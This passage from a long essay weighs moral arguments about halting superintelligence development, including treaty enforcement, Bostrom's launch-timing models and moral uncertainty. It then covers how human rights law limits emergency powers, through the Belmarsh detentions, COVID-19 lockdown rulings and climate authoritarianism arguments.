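Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, and the draft includes a process for settling disputes to prevent unnecessary action. Under the draft, members should also assume that any unauthorised work above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That assumption speeds up enforcement, but it is dangerous when force may follow, because by 2025 companies had trained models with well over 10²⁴ operations without causing a catastrophe.

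Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially decades. They concede that the halt could help authoritarian governments, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for the treaty did not exist when they wrote, and that secret projects might defeat it.

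### How far the lives of living people go

The preamble to the draft treaty warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". Yudkowsky's article emphasises the children who would die. Neither multiplies the loss by the number of people who might live later, and the case for a ban does not require it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Removing a tenth of that risk would save an expected 80 million people now alive, enough to justify very large economic losses.

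The case for military strikes is more complicated. Suppose that bombing a data centre might start a nuclear war that would kill four billion people. If the data centre had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike would save more lives in expectation than it took as long as the chance of war was below 20 per cent. But 10 per cent is an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole. If this particular data centre had one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, the chance of war would have to be below 0.2 per cent.

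Counting 10¹⁶ future people removes that restraint. Averting even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then save ten billion lives in expectation, so the strike would be worth it even if nuclear war were certain to follow, unless the war raised the risk of extinction by a similar amount. The interests of people now alive can therefore justify the treaty's limits on training, but not a nearly unlimited willingness to use force.

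Someone who believes in side constraints might make a similar distinction and treat limits on training like other safety laws. A ban on teaching and publishing is harder to accept. Bombing is harder still, because it would kill guards and engineers, and retaliation would kill people with no connection to the project.

### Bostrom's case for launching

Concern for living people may not be a reason to support the ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that they may have more to gain from superintelligence than to lose. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die fairly soon without it, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

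His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

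(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

This figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Yudkowsky's pessimism also matters. At a 99 per cent risk of failure, launching would give people an average of 14 years, so even this model would favour never launching over launching now.

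Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Life expectancy is highest after a delay of

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

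| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The most disturbing result is in the first column, where safety research makes little progress. Waiting then gains people almost nothing, so the formula gives an immediate launch as the best choice, even when the launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the middle column, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

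Bostrom tests several changes to the model. Valuing distant years less usually lengthens the optimal delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Assuming that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many also tends to lengthen it, and would explain why few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their lifespan and dying. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose. In the more elaborate models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, so that researchers can test the real system.

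He is wary of an international ban. It might become permanent, and the machinery for enforcing it might lead to a global totalitarian system. But without strict enforcement, development could continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He is more open to a short agreement in which the United States and China stop large training runs and let inspectors verify that they have stopped. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

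*Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and found that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, about 2.5 per cent of living people die during each year of delay, so the same cut is worth only about five months. The two results are compatible because they rest on different moral assumptions. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but had set it aside to keep the text from growing. He has since told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it might be one part of a more plausible theory.

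Readers have objected strongly to the paper. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. The comparison with surgery is also weaker than it looks, because a patient consents to an operation, while a launch would impose the risk on billions of people who might refuse it. Bostrom's own analysis shows that a healthy young person has reason to wait longer than a dying person. Someone who wants their grandchildren to live, or humanity to continue, would also lose more in extinction than their own remaining years.

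Other economic assumptions can also reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) weighs the risk of extinction against the prospect of great abundance and finds that people would sometimes prefer never to develop AI that could replace all human labour.

### Counting AI minds

Returning to the impersonal view does not guarantee support for a ban. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

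The reasoning he fears requires only a small change to Bostrom's larger estimate of the future, 10⁵² lives, which already includes minds running on computers. Suppose that these minds would be happy and would flourish whether or not humans survived. If a ban had one chance in a million of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be 10⁴⁶ lives. The deaths of eight billion humans would be negligible in comparison, so a utilitarian would oppose the ban even if superintelligence were certain to kill every human.

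Suppose instead that an AI built in a hurry would probably fill the universe with things of no value, and that a ban would raise the chance of a good future by one percentage point. The expected gain is 10⁵⁰ lives, ten thousand times the loss, so the same utilitarian would support the ban. The stakes are large in both cases because the future is so large, but whether the utilitarian supports a ban depends on guesses about AI consciousness and how long the ban would last.

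Several people made the second argument in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of Hendrycks's essay among effective altruists. One said that a utilitarian could want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would not promote anyone's well-being, including its own, though a third replied that it might if that were its goal. A commenter complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartial morality is wrong, and noted that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

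Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, share the doubt about AI consciousness but do not rely on it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the book's website, they welcome the idea of one day creating minds greater than ours, but call wiping out humanity a tragedy "in its own right". The site's *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives an example of the attitude they oppose, repeating an account of an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The example concerns one influential person and does not show how common the view is among people who build AI.

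### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Someone may reasonably be unsure which of these moral theories is correct. This moral uncertainty, which is distinct from uncertainty about the facts, offers a possible reply to the argument from astronomical stakes. A person who gives that argument only a small chance of being right might expect it to have only a small influence on what they do.

The best-known rule for such cases has the opposite effect. It treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, take its credence, meaning the probability you assign to its being correct. Multiply that by the option's choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the theory favours or opposes the option. Then add up the results:

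expected choiceworthiness of *A* = *p*₁ × *C*₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × *C*₂(*A*) + … + *pₙ* × *Cₙ*(*A*).

Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *C*₁(*A*) is the score of option *A* on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defended it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose scores are comparable.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Not having a ban scores zero on every view. View A counts all future people, View B counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, and View C gives great weight to freedom of research. The last column shows each view's score rescaled to plus or minus one, then multiplied by the credence in that view.

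| View | Credence | Score for the ban | Credence × score | Credence × rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | +10⁹ | +50,000,000 | +0.05 |
| B | 60% | −1,000 | −600 | −0.60 |
| C | 35% | −100 | −35 | −0.35 |
| Total | | | +49,999,365 | −0.90 |

With the original scores, View A is enough to favour the ban, even though the person is 95 per cent confident that the ban is a mistake. Credence in View A would have to fall below about one in 1.5 million for the result to change. This is fanaticism again, except that the tiny probability is of a theory being true rather than of an event happening. With the rescaled scores, the result is strongly against the ban.

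Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord studied this effect, often called swamping, in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), which considers people who are unsure how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so the stakes grow with every life added, while on many rival views they grow more slowly or stop growing. Greaves and Ord showed that as the number of lives at stake rises, maximising expected value pushes a person towards the choice favoured by the total view, or by close relatives of it, even if they think those views are probably false.

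Suppose you give 5 per cent credence to the total view and 95 per cent to a view that counts only living people, and both treat saving one living person as equally valuable. Preventing extinction then gets a weight of 0.05 × 10¹⁶, or 5 × 10¹⁴, from the total view and 7.6 × 10⁹ from the other. The total view has over 60,000 times as much influence. If each life counted a thousand times less on the total view, it would still have over 60 times as much.

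Swamping doesn't always favour the ban. Suppose one percentage point of credence moves from View B to a view on which happy AIs would fill the universe and the ban scores −10¹⁰. That view contributes −100 million, and the ban now loses by about 50 million. The theory with the largest number determines the decision, so a person could change the verdict by thinking of a more extravagant theory and giving it 1 per cent. Greaves and Ord's result is also about which outcomes are better, and does not cover theories on which some ways of producing a better outcome violate people's rights.

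### Comparing moral theories

Swamping requires scores on a common scale, and critics of the method doubt that such a scale exists. A utilitarian can say that one option is twice as good as another, but someone who believes in absolute rights may say only that torture is forbidden, which gives no number to multiply. If we score a forbidden act as minus infinity, even the smallest credence in an absolute prohibition decides the matter, and the method gives no answer when two theories forbid opposite choices.

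One response is to give up comparisons and follow the theory you find most probable. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of this in 2014. In the illustration, it means following View B and rejecting the ban. But this approach ignores every other theory, however much is at stake, and its answer can depend on how finely you divide theories. If View B were split into two versions with a probability of 30 per cent each, View C would become the most probable.

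Rescaling gives every theory's values the same range before weighting them by credence. The simple version in the table has a serious fault, because it ignores how much more a choice matters on some theories than on others. Suppose you have 40 per cent credence in a view on which the ban would save everyone's life, and 60 per cent in a view on which it would be a minor nuisance. The ban's rescaled total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so by this method you should reject it and let everyone take the risk to avoid the nuisance. Some philosophers instead rescale over a wide range of possible choices, so that extinction can count for more than trivial matters within a theory. That is an improvement, but the result depends on which choices they include.

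Rescaling is hardest to justify for the disagreement that matters most here, between the total view and the view that counts only living people. These views can agree about the value of saving someone who already exists and differ only over whether to also count people who might exist later. That shared judgment provides a natural common scale, on which the stakes are much higher under the total view. A theory based on freedom or rights has less in common with either view, so there is more reason to doubt that its stakes can be compared with theirs.

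In 2009 Bostrom described another method, which he was developing with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. This is meant to stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else.

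With the credences in the table, View A has five of the hundred delegates, so it would lose a straight vote on the ban. But its delegates care far more about extinction than about most other questions, so they could trade their votes on those questions for a milder measure. They might get a two-year halt to the largest training runs, enforced by inspectors but not airstrikes, if the other delegates considered that a small concession.

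The parliament prevents a tiny minority from dictating the outcome while still giving it some influence, which seems a sensible way to treat a theory you doubt but cannot dismiss. Its weakness is that nobody has agreed on rules for the bargaining, and the rules affect the result. For example, delegates who fear extinction have to make most of the concessions if AI companies can carry on until there is a deal, while those who want the technology have to make them if the companies must halt until then.

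## Detention without trial and pandemic lockdowns under human rights law

Philosophers have not agreed on rules for settling conflicts between liberty and the fear of catastrophe, but governments have formally accepted some in human rights treaties. The two most important are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966 and most countries have joined, and the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which binds 46 states. Their drafters had war, rebellion and dictatorship in mind, not the far future. But judges have applied the treaties to real emergencies for decades, and their tests are a good way to examine a measure whose supporters appeal to astronomical stakes.

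### Limiting a right and suspending it

Both treaties let governments restrict some rights in normal times. For instance, a state may limit freedom of movement or assembly to protect public health if the limit is necessary and a law permits it. Other rights are harder to restrict. Article 5 of the European Convention lists the only reasons a state may detain someone, such as a criminal conviction or a pending deportation. Detention for any other reason is unlawful, however dangerous the government believes the person to be.

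Derogation is a state's formal suspension of some human rights obligations during a public emergency. Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the Convention allow it on similar terms. In 1984 a group of international lawyers met at Siracusa to set out what the Covenant's wording requires, and the United Nations published their conclusions as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, gave its own interpretation in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). Neither document binds states as a treaty does, but lawyers give weight to both.

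A state may derogate only in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The Siracusa Principles describe this as an exceptional danger, actual or imminent, that affects the whole population. It must threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions, and economic trouble alone is not enough.

Each measure must also be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", so even a real emergency does not justify everything a government does during it. The Human Rights Committee thinks ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally enough to deal with a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, without derogation. Under the Covenant, emergency measures must be temporary and may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The government must officially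 proclaim the emergency and tell the other member states at once which rights it has suspended and why.

No emergency permits a state to suspend certain rights:

| Right | Protected in every emergency by the Covenant? | By the European Convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery | Yes | Yes |
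| Freedom from punishment under retroactive laws | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from prison for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | No |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Yes | No |

The Siracusa Principles add that a state may not suspend the rights on the Covenant's list "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". The ban on torture is therefore absolute, however many lives are at stake. The right to liberty is on neither list, so a government can suspend part of it. Even then, the Human Rights Committee rules out hostage-taking, secret detention and arbitrary detention, and requires that detainees still be able to go to court. The Siracusa Principles go further and reject indefinite detention in any emergency.

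### The steps of the proportionality test

Proportionality is the legal test of whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, is needed for it, and costs no more than the aim warrants. Courts word it differently, but once they have found a legal basis for the restriction, they usually take four steps:

1. The restriction must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must be capable of advancing that aim.
3. No less restrictive measure would achieve the aim.
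4. The benefit must be worth the burden on the people affected.

Suppose a city bans all public gatherings for a year to slow the spread of a virus. Protecting health is a legitimate aim, and the ban can advance it if crowds spread the virus. The ban fails the third step if masks and a limit of a hundred people would work as well. If nothing milder would work, the ban would still fail the fourth step if it prevented only a handful of mild infections, since that would not justify a year without protests.

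A restriction that fails any step is unlawful, so even a grave danger cannot justify a badly targeted measure. Only the fourth step involves weighing. The Siracusa Principles require the state to justify the restriction on "objective considerations". The same principle governs derogations, though judges often give governments more latitude in an emergency.

### The Belmarsh case

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreigners it suspected of terrorism. It could not deport some of them because they might face torture in their home countries, and it feared that it lacked the admissible evidence to convict them. Article 5 allows detention for deportation only while a state is taking steps to deport the person. The government therefore derogated from Article 5, and Parliament took two weeks to pass a law letting the Home Secretary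 detain such people without charge.

The government held sixteen people under this law, several of them at Belmarsh prison in London and some for more than three years. A special tribunal reviewed each case, partly on secret evidence, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The tribunal held that the law required a level of suspicion "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities".

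Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the detainees' challenge, *A v Home Secretary*, in December 2004. Eight accepted that there was an emergency, though two of them hesitated. Lord Hope noted that ministers had told Parliament they knew of no specific threat to Britain, and he concluded that an attack was not yet imminent. But he thought the threat of one was already an emergency, because the consequences would be appalling and the attack would probably come without warning. This generous reading of "emergency" could cover almost any ongoing danger of a terrible event, including some that people fear from new technology.

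Lord Hoffmann alone found no qualifying emergency. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people in Britain, but denied that this would endanger the country's institutions or its "existence as a civil community". In his view, the real threat to the nation's life came from "laws such as these". Human extinction would easily meet his standard, as it would Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency, so a dispute over an extinction risk would instead be about how probable and how near the danger was.

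Seven judges held that the detentions were disproportionate even if the emergency was real. Lord Hoffmann reached the same result for different reasons, and Lord Walker dissented. The government had argued that elected politicians should decide how to protect the public. Lord Bingham replied that Parliament had given the courts the job of reviewing such decisions.

The majority found three main faults in the law. It did nothing about British suspects, although by one intelligence estimate more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan. It allowed detainees to leave for any country that would accept them, and one went to France after three months, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that he was too dangerous to be free. It was also worded so broadly that it could reach supporters of groups with no connection to the emergency. Lord Bingham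 pointed out that a milder measure was already in use for one detainee on bail, who had to wear an electronic tag, stay at home and telephone a security company five times a day, and could not have a computer or mobile phone.

None of these findings required the judges to weigh the detainees' liberty against the number of people an attack might kill. They accepted the government's account of the danger and showed that the law made little sense as a response to it. Claiming higher stakes would not have helped the government, because letting a suspect move to France is harder to justify the more people he might kill.

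The finding about discrimination gives weaker protection, because a government can answer it by restricting more people. A state that confined every resident for a year to reduce the risk of extinction would not discriminate against anyone. The case note *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) records that the ruling led to the Prevention of Terrorism Act of March 2005, which replaced the detentions with control orders. These could subject both British and foreign suspects to electronic tags, curfews and limits on visitors.

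The ruling did not by itself free anyone, because British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention but cannot strike it down. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of parliamentary debates, ministers told Parliament four days after the ruling that the emergency continued and that they would ask it to renew the detention powers while they studied the judgment. Most of the remaining detainees stayed in custody until March.

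### How far courts defer

Eleven of the detainees also took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, where the British government argued that Article 5 itself lets a state balance a person's liberty against the public's safety. The court rejected this argument, holding that detention for a reason outside the closed list "cannot be made to fit by an appeal to the need to balance" the two interests. So without a valid derogation, even enormous stakes cannot make preventive detention lawful.

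The court then examined the derogation and reached the same conclusions as the House of Lords. It agreed that there had been an emergency and that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike", and it cited the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, as evidence that the danger had been real. The bombings also support the Lords' criticism of the law, since three of the four bombers had been born in Britain and a power to detain foreigners would not have applied to them.

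The European Court of Human Rights gives governments broad discretion (a "wide margin of appreciation") to decide whether an emergency exists. It accepted Britain's claim even though no other member state had derogated because of al-Qaeda. The court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) gives two examples of claims that failed, one by the colonels who seized power in Greece in 1967 and one by Armenia, which had declared an emergency over demonstrations after an election.

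When courts defer to governments, it is usually because governments are closer to events and have better information, including secret intelligence. That reason is weaker for most far-future risks, because the evidence consists largely of published forecasts and scientific arguments, which a judge can examine about as well as a minister can.

### Two pandemic rulings

Courts reviewing the COVID-19 restrictions disagreed about the law, even though they did not have to decide whether the danger was real. In March 2020 Spain's government declared a "state of alarm" and confined people to their homes, with exceptions for purposes such as buying food. The Spanish constitution allows rights to be limited under a state of alarm, but suspended only under a state of exception or a state of siege.

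More than fifty deputies of the far-right party Vox challenged Spain's lockdown, and in July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled for them by six votes to five, according to Presno Linera and García Majado of the University of Oviedo. The majority held that confining the whole population was so severe that it suspended freedom of movement. According to COVID-19 Litigation's *Spain, Constitutional Court, Sentencia 148/2021*, this holding was the most important part of the judgment.

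The court objected to the power the government had used, but did not rule out lockdowns. A Spanish government can declare a state of alarm on its own for fifteen days, but needs parliament's permission in advance to declare a state of exception. The ruling therefore gives parliament an earlier say, but it also gives governments a reason to declare a graver emergency than they otherwise would. I-CONnect's *Emergency Law in Spain* raises the question of whether a pandemic could justify a state of exception.

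Germany's parliament passed its "emergency brake" law in April 2021. When a district recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week, limits on private meetings and a curfew from 10 p.m. took effect there two days later. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both measures that November in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). It held that such measures must satisfy the ordinary constitutional tests "in every respect", and applied no special standard for emergencies.

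The German court found that protecting lives and hospitals was a legitimate aim, and that a curfew could advance it by discouraging evening visits. It found no milder measure that was clearly as effective. It considered the burden tolerable because the curfew had exceptions, applied only where infections were high, and would lapse at the end of June. Scientists disagreed about how well curfews worked, and the court let parliament rely on an assessment that was defensible on the evidence then available.

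Mondaq's *Situation of extreme danger* describes this as broad discretion without "carte blanche". The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, objected that the court emphasised parliament's latitude at almost every step, and that a great many measures can seem justifiable during a pandemic. The criticism has force, because when a test leaves the facts to the government, its strictness depends on how the government reads them. But a legislature can see within weeks whether infections are falling and change course.

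The Strasbourg court has said less than either national court about when a lockdown is lawful. In 2021 it rejected a complaint from Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, that his country's lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. Article 5 did not apply because, in the court's explanation quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the authorities had not watched him individually or cut him off from all social contact. A contributor to Strasbourg Observers (2021) objected that the judges had compared the lockdown with a poorly defined idea of house arrest and ignored its lack of safeguards. Oddly, the decision means that a mild form of house arrest for a whole population may escape Article 5, the Convention's strictest protection of liberty, leaving governments to satisfy only the looser rules on freedom of movement.

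The European Court of Human Rights came closer to setting limits in a Swiss case. Switzerland had banned public gatherings for two and a half months, on pain of criminal penalties and without derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. A trade union association complained, and the court ruled in its favour by four votes to three (*General anti-COVID measures prohibiting public events for a lengthy period*, 2022). The judgment, *Case of Communauté Genevoise d'Action Syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022), put much weight on the fact that no Swiss court had reviewed whether the ban was proportionate. The ruling no longer stands, because a larger panel dismissed the complaint in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2023), with five judges dissenting, on the ground that the association had not first tried the remedies available in Switzerland.

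### A small cut in a distant risk

Suppose a government detains a hundred scientists for a year without trial because their research might one day help to cause human extinction. It estimates that this cuts the risk by one in a hundred million. Among the eight billion people now alive, that would save 80 lives in expectation, or 3,200 years of life if each person has 40 years left. Even if a year in a cell counts as a year of life lost, the detentions take away only a hundred years. Simple weighing would favour detention even if no future people are counted, so the law has to protect the scientists by some means other than simple weighing.

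Article 5's closed list of grounds for detention does not include dangerous ideas, so the government would have to derogate. The Siracusa Principles would rule out derogation here, because they forbid emergency measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The Strasbourg approach to imminence is looser. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster within a decade could argue that this disaster might also come without warning. A court might agree that such a danger is an emergency. But if the danger is that great and that close, protecting people now alive is already a strong reason to act.

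The imminence rule is poorly suited to slower dangers, such as an asteroid due in thirty years. In practice this would rarely matter, because governments can tax people and commission rockets without suspending anyone's rights.

The detentions are easiest to challenge at the second step, where the government must show that they can reduce the risk. No experiment or historical record could show that they reduced it by one in a hundred million. Scientists elsewhere could also do the same research, just as British suspects remained free in the Belmarsh case. A court could therefore accept that there was an emergency and still conclude that the detentions did not address it.

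The third step depends on how the government describes its aim. Licences, inspections and sealed laboratories would probably remove most of any danger the scientists pose. If the aim is to bring the risk down to a tolerable level, these milder measures are enough and detention is unlawful. If the aim is to make the risk as small as possible, as maxipok recommends, any measure that leaves slightly more risk than detention fails to achieve it, and the third step gives the scientists no protection. The Siracusa Principles can avoid this result because they prohibit derogation where ordinary measures would be "adequate to deal with the threat", and a measure can be adequate without being the best one available.

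Neither treaty mentions people who have not been born, so a court has to infer from the wording how much weight to give them. Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state owes its duties to individuals within its territory and jurisdiction. In Britain, which has about 69 million people, the detentions would save about 0.7 lives in expectation, or 28 years of life. A court that counted only those people would find that the hundred years spent in cells outweighed this benefit.

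Protecting later generations could still count as part of a legitimate aim. States already bury nuclear waste deep underground partly for their sake, and Germany's Constitutional Court gave weight to future freedom in a 2021 climate ruling. A nation also outlives its members, so extinction would plainly end the life of the nation. But treating the future as part of a legitimate aim is different from giving each of 10¹⁶ possible people a separate claim and adding the claims together. The emergency articles refer to a nation and a situation it faces, and nothing in them suggests adding up individual claims.

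### Whether huge stakes could swamp the balance

A measure that survives the first three steps still has to be weighed, and critics can reasonably worry that astronomical numbers would decide the result. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy's formula for this step shows what the outcome depends on. Leaving out a factor for the general importance of each interest, it is

weight = (*I*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *R*₂).

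Here *I*₁ is the seriousness of the harm that the measure would prevent, *I*₂ is the seriousness of the interference with the right, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliability of the evidence for each. The measure passes if the result is above 1. In Alexy's basic version, seriousness is 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 for certain evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for claims that are merely not evidently false.

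Detaining the scientists is a serious and certain interference, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. Extinction is as serious as a harm can be, but the claim that these detentions would help prevent it is speculative, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1. Dividing the second product by the first gives ¼, so the detentions fail. If the seriousness of extinction were set at 10¹⁶ instead of 4, the result would be more than 600 trillion, and almost any restriction would pass.

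So very large numbers dominate the balance only if the scale has no upper limit. Alexy's scale has one, and therefore treats the destruction of a town and of humanity as equally serious. If the detentions were certain to prevent extinction, the two sides would tie at 4, and Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. That is an oddly weak case for preventing extinction. Judges do not calculate in this way, but their categories often have a similar effect. A danger either threatens the life of the nation or does not, and a government gains nothing in law by showing that the danger far exceeds that standard.

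Still, neither treaty expressly forbids a judge to be swayed by astronomical stakes. Absolute rights are the firmest safeguard against this. In the Belmarsh case, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that the ban on torture holds in the most difficult circumstances, whatever the person has done. But the treaties' short lists of absolute rights leave out most coercion, and the European Convention's exception for lawful acts of war means that its protection of life would not by itself rule out bombing a data centre.

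Requiring evidence also helps, provided that someone can challenge it. The tribunal in the Belmarsh case admitted that the open case against one detainee was "very general" and rested mainly on unsupported assertions. It upheld his detention anyway, relying on evidence kept secret from him. The Strasbourg court later held that he and three others had not had a fair chance to answer the allegations. A government worried about engineered viruses or advanced AI would often have good reasons for secrecy too, since publishing the evidence might help someone cause the disaster.

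Judicial review protected the Belmarsh detainees only after three years. It seems to work best when judges accept that a danger may be grave and then examine closely whether the measure would reduce it, and less well when they defer on both points, as the German court's critics accuse it of doing. A legal rule also cannot settle whether coercion is morally justified. A consequentialist who was sure that torturing one person would save humanity would think the absolute ban on torture mistaken in that case, but might still want governments to obey it, because governments are often wrong when they feel sure.

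### Emergencies that do not end

The Human Rights Committee holds that a state that derogates must make restoring normal life its main objective. Yet Egypt's state of emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012. The European Court of Human Rights has never required an emergency to be temporary, according to its own guide, and it accepted the one in Northern Ireland for many years. The court does apply the test more strictly as a danger fades, but this gives little protection if the danger stays the same.

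Restrictions can also outlast the emergency by moving into ordinary law. Britain withdrew its al-Qaeda derogation in 2005 but used control orders until 2011, then replaced them with a milder version. During the pandemic, most European states imposed lockdowns without derogating. Some lawyers consider this worse than openly suspending rights, because a state that derogates must admit that its measures are exceptional and report when they end. If courts stretch the ordinary rules to cover a lockdown, those rules may protect people less after the pandemic.

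A long-lasting extinction risk would make this problem much harder. If the time of perils lasts two centuries, an emergency declared now would still bind people several generations from now. Annual reviews would help little, since each would find about the same danger as the last. The German curfew ended in a district when infections stayed below the limit for five working days, which anyone could check, but nobody has a comparable measure of extinction risk.

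The legal distinction between limiting rights and derogating from them suggests a better way to handle such dangers. Cities manage the constant danger of fire through permanent building codes, without suspending anyone's rights. Safety rules for laboratories and AI companies can also be permanent, because they leave people free to challenge them in court and to persuade a legislature to change them. A government needs an emergency to detain people without charge, and it is hard to describe a danger expected to last for centuries as an emergency.

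## Emergency powers against climate change

Climate change will also be a danger for centuries, because some of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for thousands of years. Some writers nevertheless want governments to treat it as an emergency. David Shearman, an Australian professor of medicine, and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith argued in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007) that democracies could not act in time and that trained experts should rule instead. The British scientist James Lovelock told the Guardian in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war, and that countries might have to suspend democracy for a while.

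These proposals, like Heilbroner's in the 1970s, assume that authoritarian governments would handle the problem better. The political theorist Ross Mittiga leaves that open and asks whether such a government could have the right to rule.

### Safety before consent

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues in five steps:

1. A government must be able to keep its people safe, now and in the future. Mittiga calls this foundational legitimacy.
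2. It must also use its power in ways that the people under it can accept. He calls this contingent legitimacy.
3. Most governments can do both. When a grave emergency makes that impossible, safety comes first, because nobody can live well without living.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
5. So a legitimate government may have to suspend some rights or democratic procedures to deal with it.

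The first step comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that any government able to keep the peace was legitimate. Mittiga follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in treating safety as only the first requirement. The second requirement is "contingent" because people's views of what makes a government acceptable change over time. Many Europeans, for example, once cared more about a king's ancestry than about anyone's consent. For the third step, Mittiga points out that Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the American Civil War, and that democracies restricted movement during the pandemic, often without people concluding that their governments had lost the right to rule.

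Mittiga thinks it could become legitimate for governments to limit meat eating, censor climate denial and seize energy companies. They might also bar candidates with ties to polluting industries, or overturn referendums that reject carbon taxes. Any such measure would have to be necessary, likely to work and proportionate. Mittiga calls his argument a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarianism. In his view, people who don't want such powers to become legitimate should prevent the emergencies that call for them.

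The argument doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. Mittiga cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Stern that two or three degrees of warming would kill an additional 165,000 to 250,000 children a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. But he overstates the cuts required, writing that the world must reduce emissions by 80 per cent by 2030 for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 degrees. The UN climate panel's 2018 report put the necessary cut in carbon dioxide at about 45 per cent from 2010 levels, which was still far more than governments' combined plans would have achieved.

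### The Journal of Democracy exchange

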